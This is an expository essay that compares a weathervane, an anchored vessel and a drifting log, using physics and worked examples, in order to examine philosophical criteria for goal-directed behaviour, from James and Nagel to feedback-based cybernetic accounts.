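# Goal-directed behaviour and mechanical response: the weathervane, the anchored vessel and the drifting log

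## How the weathervane, the anchored vessel and the drifting log move

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that occurs because it tends to bring about a particular outcome, as when a cat crosses a yard to get at a bird. A mechanical response is a change that present forces produce directly, without the thing sensing error or selecting among means, as when a door slams in a draught. Behaviour here means any change in a thing that an observer can detect from outside, such as moving, turning, speeding up or stopping. The cat and the door are easy to classify, but the difference between them is much harder to state. Biologists, engineers and philosophers still disagree about it, mostly over what the word "because" in the first definition requires. The answer also bears on whether a system that behaves suitably shows any understanding of what it is doing.

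Some simple objects are harder to classify than the cat or the door. When the wind shifts, a weathervane on a barn roof turns, overshoots a little, swings back and settles with its pointer towards the new wind. If someone pushes it aside, it comes back. When the tide turns, a yacht anchored in an estuary swings through a wide arc until its bow faces the new stream, and a visitor might suppose that someone aboard had steered it. A log floating down a river passes to the left of one rock and to the right of another, circles in an eddy, leaves it, and reaches the sea some days later. An onlooker who knew nothing about wind or water could reasonably describe each of these objects as heading for something.

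### The weathervane

A weathervane is a pointer on a vertical pivot, with far more surface behind the pivot than in front of it. When the vane points a few degrees off the wind, air strikes one side of the tail and pushes it sideways. Because the tail is behind the pivot, this push swings the tail downwind and the pointer upwind. If the vane swings past the wind direction, air strikes the other side of the tail and the push reverses. When the vane is in line with the wind, air flows equally past both sides and there is no sideways push.

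For small angles the motion follows a standard equation:

I·θ'' + D·θ' + N·θ = 0

Here θ is the angle between the vane and the wind, in radians, θ' is the rate at which that angle changes, and θ'' is the rate at which θ' changes. Hammam and Wood (2026), in *Analytical Solutions of the Minimal Nonlinear Equation for the Yaw Response*, reach an equation of this form as the small-angle limit of a longer one, which they use for wind vanes and for the tail fins that keep small wind turbines facing the wind. Two of its coefficients depend on the wind:

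N = ½ρU²·A·a·r

D = N·r/U

N measures how strongly the wind turns the vane back for each radian of misalignment, and D measures how strongly the air resists the swing. This resistance arises because the tail moves sideways through the air at speed r·θ' while the vane turns, so the air meets the tail at an angle of roughly θ + r·θ'/U instead of θ. Multiplying that angle by N gives the restoring term, N·θ, and the damping term, N·r·θ'/U.

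| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | density of the air | 1.2 kg/m³ |
| U | wind speed | 5 m/s |
| A | area of the tail | 0.05 m² |
| a | growth of the tail's side-force coefficient with angle | 3 per radian |
| r | distance from the pivot to the middle of the tail | 0.3 m |
| I | moment of inertia: the vane's resistance to a change in its rate of turning | 0.02 kg·m² |
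| N | restoring turning force per radian of misalignment | 0.675 N·m |
| D | opposing turning force per radian per second of swing | 0.0405 N·m·s |

Suppose someone holds this vane 10° off the wind and lets go. The restoring turning force is about 0.12 N·m, roughly what a 40-gram weight would exert at the end of a 0.3 m arm. The natural frequency is √(N/I), or 5.8 radians per second, and the vane completes a full swing in about 1.1 seconds after a small correction for damping. The damping ratio, D/(2√(I·N)), is about 0.17. At a ratio of 0 the vane would swing forever, and at 1 it would return to the wind line without crossing it. At 0.17 each swing reaches 57% of the one before, so the vane goes from 10° on one side to 5.7° on the other, then 3.3°, then 1.9°. After about three seconds it stays within half a degree of the wind. The standards body ASTM (2017) has testers displace a vane in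 a wind tunnel, measure the overshoot, and calculate the damping ratio from it.

Doubling the wind speed quadruples N and doubles the frequency but does not change the damping ratio, so the vane goes through the same overshoots in half the time. At either wind speed, about 5.5 metres of air pass the vane during each full swing, so its response depends on how much air has passed.

In still air U is zero, and so are N and D. The equation reduces to I·θ'' = 0, which means that a vane at rest stays at whatever heading it has. A vane with a heavy tail on a tilted post is an exception, because gravity would give it a preferred heading. Gayout, Gylfason and colleagues (2023), in *Fluidelastic modeling of a weathercock stabilization in a uniform flow*, similarly note that a perfectly balanced vane has no natural rate of swing, and that the rate they measured came from the air. Hammam and Wood note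 that friction in the bearing can matter in very light wind. If the bearing of the example vane resisted with 0.001 N·m, the vane could stick 8° or 9° off a wind of 0.5 m/s, but less than a tenth of a degree off a wind of 5 m/s.

Gayout and colleagues tested the simple equation by mounting a thin disc on a balanced arm, which turned on a nearly frictionless air bearing in a wind tunnel. They released the disc broadside to the flow 751 times, using fourteen configurations and a range of wind speeds. After the first swing, it moved very much like the damped oscillator in the equation. The formulas gave the right order of magnitude for both frequency and damping, but they consistently overestimated the frequency and slightly underestimated the damping, partly because a swinging disc drags some air along with it. A real vane of the example's dimensions would probably swing a little more slowly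 and settle a little sooner than the equation predicts. Kerhascoët, Laurent and colleagues (2016), in *Methodology for Optimal Wind Vane Design*, tested a similar model on seventeen yacht vanes. For tails of moderate proportions, the model predicted frequency to within 3% and damping to within 9%. The linear form fails at large angles. The airflow over the disc breaks down at around 40°, and Hammam and Wood put the onset of important nonlinear effects at about 45°, although they also find traces of them at much smaller angles.

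Physicists call the general pattern a stable equilibrium, which is a state to which forces return a system after a small disturbance. A vane in a wind has one, with its tail directly downwind. It also has an unstable equilibrium, with its tail directly upwind. The sideways push is zero there too, but if the tail moves even slightly to one side, the wind pushes it further and the vane swings right round.

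A vane's stable heading is where the turning forces cancel, which need not be the direction of the wind. The current edition of the test standard, ASTM (2023), defines "dynamic vane bias" as the angle between the centre line of the wind tunnel and the position in which the vane comes to rest. A vane with a bent tail will settle a few degrees off the wind and, if disturbed, will return to that heading as dependably as a good vane returns to the wind direction.

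### The anchored vessel

An anchor cable holds a vessel's bow roughly in place and leaves the rest free to swing. Wind pushes on the parts above the water and current pushes on the hull below. Together they turn the vessel until it trails downwind or downstream of its anchor. To this extent the vessel moves like a weathervane, with the hull acting as the tail.

Unlike the vane, the anchored vessel faces both wind and current. *Shiphandling Forces Uncontrollable*, a set of training notes for US Navy officers, gives the rule of thumb that 30 knots of wind exerts about as much force as 1 knot of current, though this varies with how much of the ship is above and below the water. Elementary physics gives nearly the same ratio. Water is about 830 times as dense as air, and the force of a stream grows with the square of its speed, so for equal areas the ratio should be the square root of 830, or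 about 29.

When wind and current come from different directions, the vessel usually settles on a heading between them, where their turning forces cancel. In a 1-knot current from the north and a 30-knot wind from the east, it comes to rest facing north-east, on the crude assumptions that both push at the same distance behind the bow and that each turning force grows with the sine of the angle between the bow and the stream. If the wind drops to 15 knots, its force falls to a quarter and the vessel settles only 14° from the current. In both cases the bow faces neither stream, so an onlooker who took the vessel to be turning to meet either the wind or the current would have to call its heading a mistake.

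Waves can shift the balance further. Oil companies moor some production and storage tankers to a turret, a bearing that lets the ship swing freely, so that it will turn by itself towards the strongest wind, waves or current. According to *Heading instability of moored ships in long waves*, this arrangement works poorly in long swell, when a ship may settle 50° to 60° away from the oncoming waves. Tests on a 1:60 scale model reproduced the effect, particularly when the waves were about as long as the ship. This heading is a stable equilibrium, so a ship nudged away from it will return. But it is the wrong heading for the people who chose the mooring, because they wanted the turret to keep the bow towards the weather.

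Some vessels never settle. *UFC 4-159-03* (2005), the US Department of Defense's criteria for moorings, distinguishes three things that a ship on a single mooring may do in a steady wind and a constant current. It may lie almost still, with the forces on it in balance. It may "fishtail", moving forwards, backwards and sideways and turning as its centre of gravity traces a butterfly-shaped path. Or it may "horse", following a U-shaped path with little turning. Fishtailing and horsing can put high loads on the mooring even in these steady conditions.

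An anchored vessel can keep swinging from side to side because it can slide as well as turn. The wind catches one side of the bow and pushes the hull towards the other side, until the cable tightens and pulls the bow round through the wind. The wind then catches the opposite side and the hull slides back. If each swing draws as much energy from the wind as it loses to the water, the motion continues indefinitely. Journée and Massie (2001), in *Offshore Hydromechanics*, describe a tanker of 200,000 tons deadweight that swung like this on a rope from its bow, with large peaks of tension in the rope. Whether such a ship swings or settles depends on the length of the rope and the angle between wind and current, so changing the rope's length can be enough to make a swinging ship settle.

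Swinging can make an anchor lose its hold. In tests reported by the boating magazine Good Old Boat, anchors that had held in 60 knots of wind gave way at the same spot under a swinging boat in as little as 15 knots. Something similar can happen to large ships. In May 2020 the cargo vessel Nomadic Milde, at anchor in the Mississippi near New Orleans, began to swing in a current of 4 to 5 knots. According to *Dragging anchor and maritime accidents*, by the insurer UK P&I Club, the ship then dragged its anchors, collided with another anchored ship, struck a dock and ran aground. Once the anchors no longer held, the current that had kept the ship in line with its cable carried it down the river.

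### The drifting log

A drifting log has no cable, and it behaves roughly like a ship that nobody is steering. *Controls Fixed Stability*, a set of course notes on ship motion, describes a self-propelled ship with its rudder left alone as having neither positional nor directional stability. If something knocks it off its line, no force brings it back. The notes contrast this with a ship under tow, which the towline brings back, at least when the ship is not fishtailing. A log pushed two metres towards the bank will carry on downstream from its new position, perhaps passing the next rock on the other side.

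The water restores only the log's speed relative to the water. Suppose a log 4 metres long, with a mass of 170 kg, lies at rest across a stream that flows at 1 m/s. If about 0.7 m² of its side is under water and its drag coefficient is 1, the water initially pushes it with a force of about 350 newtons. The push weakens as the log speeds up, because drag depends on the difference between the two speeds, and within about ten seconds the log is moving at nine-tenths of the stream's speed. If a gust slows it down, the water speeds it up again. The log therefore has a stable equilibrium in speed, at which it moves with the surrounding water, but none in position. This is the main physical difference between the log and the other two objects, since the wind returns a vane to a heading and the stream returns a vessel (if it settles) to a position behind its anchor.

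The log also turns, because it often has one end in the fast water of midstream and the other in slack water near the bank. Ships can be affected in the same way. According to the Navy's training notes, a current acts uniformly on a hull unless only part of the hull lies in it, as when a ship enters or leaves a slip. If the water moves 0.2 m/s faster at one end of a 4-metre log than at the other, the log turns by about 3° a second, and in half a minute it swings from lying across the stream to lying along it, or the reverse.

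The river flows round the rocks and carries the log with it. Water piles up slightly against the upstream face of a rock, and the raised pressure pushes the oncoming water to either side. A small floating object follows the divided current almost exactly. A log follows it less closely because it is heavy enough to carry straight on for a while and long enough to lie in several strands of the current at once. Which side of the rock it passes depends mainly on which side of the line where the current divides it is on when it arrives, and a difference of a few centimetres in its position upstream may decide this. A log that arrives squarely on the line may strike the rock, pivot on it and slide off, or it may lodge there.

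Many logs strand on gravel bars, jam across rocks or catch on other logs, and stay there until a flood lifts them. Some become waterlogged and sink. An observer on the beach at the river's mouth counts only the logs that got through, which makes logs look better at reaching the sea than they are. Gravity pulls the water downhill and the water carries the log, so the sea has no special role in the log's motion. If the same river drained into an inland lake, the log would end up there instead.

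### Pushes and signals

The wind turns a vane by pushing on it, but it can also cause something it hardly pushes to turn. Kerhascoët and colleagues worked on vanes for single-handed racing yachts, whose automatic pilots use wind direction as a source of information. A sensor reads the angle of the vane, a circuit passes the reading to the pilot, and a motor moves the rudder. The wind acts on the vane at the masthead as a force but affects the rudder as a signal, which is not simply a weaker force.

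A push supplies the energy for the movement it causes, and its direction and size determine that movement. A signal leaves the receiver to supply the energy and determine the movement. The motor that turns the rudder runs on the boat's battery, and the same reading from the vane may turn the rudder to port, to starboard or not at all, depending on the course the sailor has set. Reversing two wires would make every correction go the wrong way, even in the same wind. A signal, unlike a force, can also be false. If the vane jams, the autopilot will keep steering by the old wind direction after the wind shifts. The air still pushes on the jammed vane, but the bearing holds it in place.

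A vane overshoots and swings before it settles, so its angle at a given moment is a poor guide to the wind. The French group therefore added a filter, a program in the yacht's electronics that uses the equation of the vane's motion to work out the wind direction from the swinging. In a test with a 14° disturbance in a wind of 10 m/s, the vane took about 500 milliseconds to come within 5% of its final reading, while the filter's estimate took 90.

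People also use signals. The Navigator's *Dragging anchor during strong winds leads to collision* (2025) retells an accident report in which strong gusts set an anchored bulk carrier swinging and the movement tripped an alarm. The officer on watch saw that the ship was drifting towards another and called the master, and the crew let out more chain. The gusts moved the ship by force but influenced the crew only through the alarm and what the officer could see. A crew with different orders might have started the engine instead.

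None of the three objects contains a signal that registers its situation, whether that is the vane's misalignment, the hull's heading or the rock ahead of the log. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, draw a related distinction based on effort. On their account, a goal resembles a stable equilibrium in that the system returns to it from various starting points. But a merely stable system returns without doing any work, while a goal-directed one must actively intervene to maintain a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. A thermostat and its heater, for example, hold a room at 20° on a winter night when it would otherwise cool. By that standard, the vane, the vessel and the log all respond mechanically, since the wind, the tide and the slope of the valley do all the work.

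Giancotti, in *See the Living Loops*, counts the weathervane as a case of "passive control", a loop that corrects a discrepancy without sensors. He even allows it a goal, because its designer chose the state it returns to. He sees no sharp division between passive and active control, only a difference in how many steps lie between the discrepancy and its correction. He is surely right that intermediate cases exist, but the number of steps seems a doubtful measure of them. If twenty gears and a dozen levers connected the tail of a vane to its pointer, the wind would still be pushing the pointer round, only less efficiently. The yacht's pilot, unlike the gears, has a stage at which the response depends on a reading and a setting, and no longer on the direction and strength of the push.

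The fact that forces move the three objects does not show that they lack goals, because forces move everything that moves. A salmon holds its place in a river by pushing on the water with its muscles, and nerves activate those muscles through the flow of charged particles. A complete physical account of the salmon would mention no other kind of cause. If mechanism excluded purpose by definition, no animal or person would have purposes, and the term "goal-directed behaviour" would apply to nothing. So even a complete physical explanation of the vane does not by itself settle whether the vane has a goal. If the vane differs from the salmon in this respect, something else must explain the difference. What must be true of a physical system, beyond its regular arrival at some end state, for it to behave as it does because of the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about?

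## Persistence and plasticity: reaching the same end despite disturbance

One long-standing test is whether behaviour still reaches its end when something gets in the way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo. If nothing intervenes, the filings move straight to the magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card and never go round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog in an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and stay trapped at the top, although a short descent to the rim would free them. The frog explores until it swims down and gets out under the rim. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed, whereas Romeo's end is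 fixed and his path can change. He took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of mind.

Getting round an obstacle often requires moving away from the goal for a while, as the frog does when it swims down in order to go up. The vane, the vessel and the log do not do this and, like the filings, stay against whatever blocks them. Suppose a vane points 90° to the right of the wind and a peg on the roof blocks its return at 45°. The wind will hold it against the peg indefinitely, although it could reach the wind line by turning 315° the other way. A yacht that swings against a jetty when the tide turns will lie there until the tide turns again. A log that reaches a dam will stay there even if an open side channel leaves the river fifty metres upstream, because nothing carries it back to the channel.

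A detour is weaker evidence of mind than James's example of Romeo suggests. James also described experiments on a headless frog. When an experimenter put acid on its right knee, the right foot wiped it off, and if he had amputated that foot, the left foot often wiped it off instead. James's near contemporaries Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the leg had moved in order to remove the acid. James left open whether they were right, and a spinal cord that simply activated the other leg when the irritation continued would produce the same result.

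The hunting spider Portia makes long detours to reach its prey, even when this takes the prey out of sight, and it appears to survey the ground first. The philosopher Samir Okasha writes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that experiments have shown the spider does not plan, but chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Even water can get round a dam, by rising until it spills over the lowest point in the surrounding land. This may lead it into a side valley, and it may carry the drifting log with it.

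The psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, listed further marks of goal-seeking. An organism's energy flows into channels that bring it nearer the goal, guided by some awareness of the goal, however vague. The activity tends to continue until the organism reaches the goal, then stops. The organism finds progress pleasant and failure unpleasant. An outside observer can check whether a movement continues until it reaches some state and then stops, but awareness and pleasure are harder to check.

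The vane passes the observable part of the test, since it swings until it is in line with the wind and then comes to rest. The log does not, because it keeps drifting with the currents when it is at sea. It does stop on a gravel bar, so by this test the gravel bar would be a more plausible goal than the sea. This would not have troubled McDougall, who considered awareness essential and denied that any mechanism could explain striving. Philosophers who wanted a mechanistic account had to leave awareness out and identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward marks alone.

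### Nagel's two criteria

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel attempted such an account in the 1960s and 1970s, which Bedau describes and criticises in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. For Nagel, behaviour is plastic with respect to an end state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external changes that could keep it from that state. One of his examples is mammalian blood, which stays about 90% water. On Nagel's simplified physiology, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both adjust their rates when the proportion of water changes. Neither criterion requires awareness, so both can apply to a person, an embryo or an engine.

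The vane meets both criteria. It returns to the wind from 10° or 170°, clockwise or anticlockwise, and does so again whenever someone pushes it aside. A vessel that settles also meets them, as long as its anchor holds. Whether the log meets them depends on which end the observer has in mind. It doesn't if the end is a particular line down the river, because nothing restores its position, but it does if the end is the sea, since logs from different tributaries get there, on either side of any given rock and after any number of delays.

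The log fails to reach the same end when a dam blocks every route except one that the water does not take. But Nagel's phrase "within limits" makes it hard to tell whether this failure shows a lack of persistence. Every system has limits, and a dam could count as a limit on the log's persistence just as a high enough wall would count as a limit on Romeo's.

Nagel's criteria are easier to meet than James's because Nagel counts a thing as plastic if it can reach its end either by different routes or from different starting points. Iron filings scattered round a magnet meet the second condition, although none of them can get round a card placed in between. A thing can reach an end from many starting points if the forces on it point towards that end from everywhere nearby, but changing route after meeting an obstacle requires more.

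The criteria also leave it unclear which state is the goal. A log that heads persistently for the sea also heads persistently for the estuary, salt water and lower ground. Okasha notes more generally that a system's actual behaviour fits many different goals. Malfunctions make the difficulty worse. The vane with a bent tail and the tankers in a long swell both return dependably to the wrong heading. Bedau observes that a defective system would, on this account, have the wrong goal, whereas we would naturally say that it misses the right one.

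Okasha gives the opposite example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. The salmon is still heading for the stream, although no path leads there and no such end state exists. If a log's river came to end in a desert basin, the log would not still be heading for the sea in the same sense. People also abandon goals after one setback, or pursue them erratically, so a lack of persistence does not show that someone had no goal.

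### The equilibrium problem

The most damaging objection is that the criteria of persistence and plasticity are too easy to meet. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back whenever someone flicks it away. A pendulum disturbed by a gust comes to rest again at the lowest point of its arc. Both are persistent and plastic, but hardly anyone thinks that either has a goal. Nagel himself conceded that his two criteria apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a further condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but includes the woodpecker hunting for grubs.

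One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel thought this would make the concept useless, since it would apply to nearly everything. Another response is to say that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

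Nagel himself responded by adding a requirement of independence, or "orthogonality", to exclude systems that are too simple. Within certain limits, the value of one variable at any given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau looked for a counterexample to each possible reading and to some later proposals.

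The simplest reading requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. This excludes an ideal marble and an ideal pendulum. But a pendulum could hang from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. Its period would then depend on gravity and temperature, which are independent, and it would still come to rest pointing straight down. A pendulum could also hang from a balloon whose height is controlled by air pressure, since gravity weakens by about 0.3% over a climb of 10 km. Both pendulums meet the condition and neither has a goal, so the counterexamples succeed. Nearly every real pendulum is a counterexample too, because air resistance and small changes in length affect it.

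Temperature and altitude alter the swing of these pendulums, but only gravity brings them back. A defender of Nagel could therefore require two independent restoring forces, as in the blood, where kidneys and muscles both contribute. Bedau replies with a steel bob that swings above a magnet, so that gravity and magnetism each pull it back to the lowest point. This counterexample also succeeds, because adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. Requiring two forces also seems too strict, since it would exclude a thermostat that controls only a heater and so has only one way to restore the temperature.

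Perhaps the restoring forces must be coordinated as well as independent. Gravity and magnetism are not coordinated, so this condition excludes the magnetic pendulum. Bedau argues that it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration of water, not to each other. This objection is only partly convincing, because it relies on Nagel's simplified physiology. In a real mammal, the brain monitors the concentration of the blood and adjusts both thirst and the kidneys, so a real mammal might meet the condition. However, the thermostat with its single heater would still fail, so coordination cannot be required of every system that defenders of the approach want to include.

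Another suggestion is to require instead that the forces restoring a system be independent of those that deflect it. The force that returns a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, so the displacement determines the size of the force. The condition therefore excludes pendulums, but it also excludes the systems it was meant to include. A healthy animal, for example, gets rid of more water after drinking a litre than after drinking a glass. Bedau's objection is decisive here, because a persistent system is one whose corrections match its disturbances, and a condition that forbids this match rules out persistence itself.

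Nagel tried to rescue the idea by allowing any match that the system's own structure brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match depends on the connection as well as on laws of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on structure, because a flicked marble would not come back if the bowl had no sides. Nor would a vane return without its tail, or a yacht without its cable. This reply succeeds unless "structure" means structure that exists for the sake of the result, which would bring in the idea of purpose Nagel was trying to explain.

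The last proposal requires the connection between disturbance and correction to be complex and indirect. Bedau answers with an absurd machine that has two coupled pendulums in a gravity-free chamber, an electromagnet that runs off a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He is right that the machine has no goal, but most of its complexity lies in the conditions under which the bob swings, and the step from displacing the bob to pulling it back remains short. The vane imagined earlier, with twenty gears between its tail and its pointer, is a better counterexample because its chain from disturbance to correction is long.

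| Added condition | Marble in a bowl | Water in the blood | Vane | Anchored vessel | Log heading for the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Two independent restoring forces | fails | passes | fails | passes when wind and current both act | fails |
| Coordinated restoring forces | fails | fails in the simplified version | fails | fails | fails |
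| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| A match that depends on the system's structure | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes, if the river bed is part of the system |
| Complex and indirect connection | fails | passes | fails | fails | fails |

The requirement of two restoring forces has an especially odd result, since a yacht would then have a goal on a windy day but not in a calm. Only the requirement of an indirect connection sorts all five cases as most people would. The vane with gears shows that the length of the connection cannot be the reason, so the relevant difference may be the kind of connection, as it is between the gears and the yacht's autopilot. Bedau concludes, more radically, that no condition on causes alone is enough and that the behaviour must also be of value to someone or something.

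### Systems far from equilibrium

Some definitions still appeal to causes. Heylighen, whose earlier account with Joslyn relied on effort, has since proposed a definition in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system tends towards, and its basin is the set of starting points from which the system gets there. As Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) describe the proposal in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin. Persistence and plasticity both follow from this. The ball in the bowl needs no supply of energy to stay at the bottom, so Heylighen excludes it by restricting the definition to systems far from equilibrium, where a continuing flow of energy maintains the state, as fuel maintains a candle flame.

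The restriction works for the marble but gives unclear or strange results for the other three objects. A vane at rest uses no energy, yet it returns to its heading only while the wind blows, so the result depends on whether "the system" includes the wind. The same is true of a settled yacht in a tide and a log in a river.

A vessel that fishtails fits the definition much better. The wind keeps supplying the energy for its swings, and after a knock it will generally return to the same repeating path. The restriction would therefore give a vessel that never settles a better claim to a goal than one that lies quietly at anchor. The vortex over a bathtub drain is a similar problem. It lasts only while water runs through it, and it re-forms after someone stirs it, but few people would say it has a goal. Heylighen could answer, in line with his earlier account, that the system itself must do the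 work. That would exclude all these cases, but the source of the work would then distinguish goal-directed systems from the rest, and distance from equilibrium would add little.

### A scale that includes the marble

Cool and colleagues object that the restriction excludes too much. They study Lenia, a computer world in which each cell of a grid has a value between 0 and 1. At every step the program updates the whole grid by one rule:

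A(t+1) = clip[A(t) + Δt·G(K∗A(t))]

Here A(t) is the grid at time t, K∗A(t) is a weighted average of the cells around each cell, G is a fixed function that turns this average into growth or decay, and Δt is the size of the step. "Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Some versions of the rule produce small patterns that hold their shape and travel across the grid. The model has no energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes these patterns however they behave.

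The team put four of these patterns into ten environments with blocked regions, from which cells could receive no information. The program left the blocked cells out of each average and rescaled what remained. The team started each pattern at the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and ran it for 2,000 steps each time. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the blocked regions or move along their edges, although nobody had designed them to do so. The team calls this avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. The fourth pattern usually died on contact with a blocked region.

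To find out how the turning worked, they placed a permanent block of three by three cells at each active point of each pattern. Blocks on the right flank turned a pattern left, and blocks on the left turned it right. The places where a block caused a large turn were next to places where one killed the pattern or destroyed its form, and large turns occurred only after long recoveries in which the pattern became badly distorted. Patterns turn because the rule restores their shape but has no preferred heading, so a pattern can recover completely from a disturbance and still end up travelling in another direction.

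Cool and colleagues suggest that a measure of goal-directedness might be built from such features: how many ways a system can vary while remaining in its attractor, how disturbances move it among those variations, and what happens near the edge of the basin. The measure would place the ball in the bowl on the same scale as Lenia patterns and human beings. This partly answers Nagel's worry about a concept that applies to everything, because such a concept can still be useful if it comes in degrees, as temperature does. But nobody has yet built the measure, and the team leaves open whether these features could support one.

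The three objects show how odd its rankings might be. A vane has one resting heading and a fixed pivot, so it would rank close to the marble. A settled yacht in a steady stream is much the same. The log has more freedom. After a shove it recovers its speed but not its position, and near a rock the current usually moves it aside. On these features it resembles the Lenia patterns more than the vane does, and would probably score higher.

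Such a ranking might be a good guide to how flexibly things recover, but it would not show that any of them moves because of where the movement leads. Cool and colleagues say that the patterns contain no explicit representation of danger, and that the same kind of dynamics could have turned them towards the blocked regions.

### Larger structures that direct smaller things

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea accept a version of the conclusion that Nagel wanted to avoid. In their field theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure that directs it. They call this structure a field, using the word very broadly. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) applies the theory to animals, machines and some simple physical systems. A nutrient gradient directs a bacterium, a ship's sound directs a homing torpedo, and gravity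 directs a ball in a funnel. Because the field covers a wide area, it can guide a thing from many starting points and redirect it after a knock. On this theory, persistence and plasticity are therefore signs of goal-directedness but do not define it.

Babcock and McShea also require some freedom to deviate. They count a ball in a funnel as goal-directed to some degree because it can bounce off bumps on its way down, but they exclude a ball in a tight tube because it cannot deviate. This freedom can come from collisions, a second field that overlaps the first, or processes inside the thing itself. Their example of overlapping fields is a beach ball that floats down a river until a wind blows it back upstream.

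By these standards all three objects are at least slightly goal-directed. The wind directs the vane, while gusts and knocks can push it out of line. Wind and current both act on the anchored vessel, and its bow settles in a direction between them. The river directs the log, and rocks knock it off course. If a timber company sent the same log down a narrow flume, it would reach the bottom far more reliably, but there would be much less reason to call it goal-directed, because it would have little room to deviate.

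The theory does separate these objects from animals by how much of their direction comes from inside. Babcock and McShea contrast crumpled paper, which goes where the wind blows it, with an animal that walks upwind. On his page at Duke University's *Teleology*, McShea describes driving to the post office to post a letter. On the way he stops for a newspaper, takes a phone call and detours round a closed road. He speculates that the wish to post the letter acts as a field within the brain and directs his thoughts and movements from above. If he is right, the theory can explain why Romeo gets over the wall while the filings stay behind the card, since the structure that directs Romeo travels with him.

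Babcock and McShea's account is less convincing about the bacterium and the torpedo. They hold that guidance always comes from the field, and that internal machinery only detects the field and responds to it. This explains a vane's behaviour almost completely, because the wind that indicates the direction also pushes the vane, but it leaves out an important part of a torpedo's behaviour. The noise of a ship's engines can draw a torpedo towards the ship and drive a shoal of herring away from it. The sound is the same, so the difference in direction must come from what happens inside the torpedo and the herring.

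## Feedback: sensing an error and correcting it

By the middle of the Second World War engineers knew how to build a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. Microphones on either side of the nose pick up the noise of the ship's engines, a circuit compares the two signals, and the rudder turns the torpedo towards the louder side until they match. In this kind of control, called negative feedback, a sensed difference from a reference value drives action that reduces the difference. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose, in both animals and machines, is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

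### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, ignoring how the object is built. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and divided it four times.

They first asked where the energy comes from. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for a given reaction, even if it stored that energy earlier. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. It is also passive if the object only controls energy that stays outside it throughout, as in their example of a soaring bird.

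"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The phrase "may be interpreted" is admittedly vague, but the paper appeals to voluntary action to show that the idea of purpose is still needed. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate orders. On this account, not all machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition, and a gun can fire at random, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

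The third division depends on whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way, as they do for the torpedo. But a snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from its eye through its brain to its muscles in time to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback.

The last distinction is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows a moving source wherever it is, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The three men suspected that other mammals manage only low orders of prediction, and that this partly sets humans apart.

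| Division | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | clock, torpedo, cat | thrown stone, soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random (active behaviour only) | torpedo, striking snake | clock, gun fired at random |
| With or without feedback (purposeful behaviour only) | torpedo, amoeba | striking snake |
| Predictive or not (feedback behaviour only) | cat after a mouse | amoeba, bloodhound on a trail |

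The first division excludes the weathervane, the anchored vessel and the drifting log, because wind and water supply the energy for everything they do. Only active behaviour is divided further, so the question of whether they have a purpose does not arise. The same division excludes the marble and the pendulum, so the classification avoids the equilibrium problem. All five are excluded by their source of energy, before feedback is considered.

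### The soaring bird

The paper's own example, a soaring vulture, shows the problem with the energy criterion. A vulture circling in a column of warm air climbs without flapping because the rising air lifts it. It tilts its wings and tail to stay inside the column and moves to another when the lift fades. The classification groups this behaviour with that of the log, although a vulture soaring in search of a carcass is a very clear case of purposeful behaviour.

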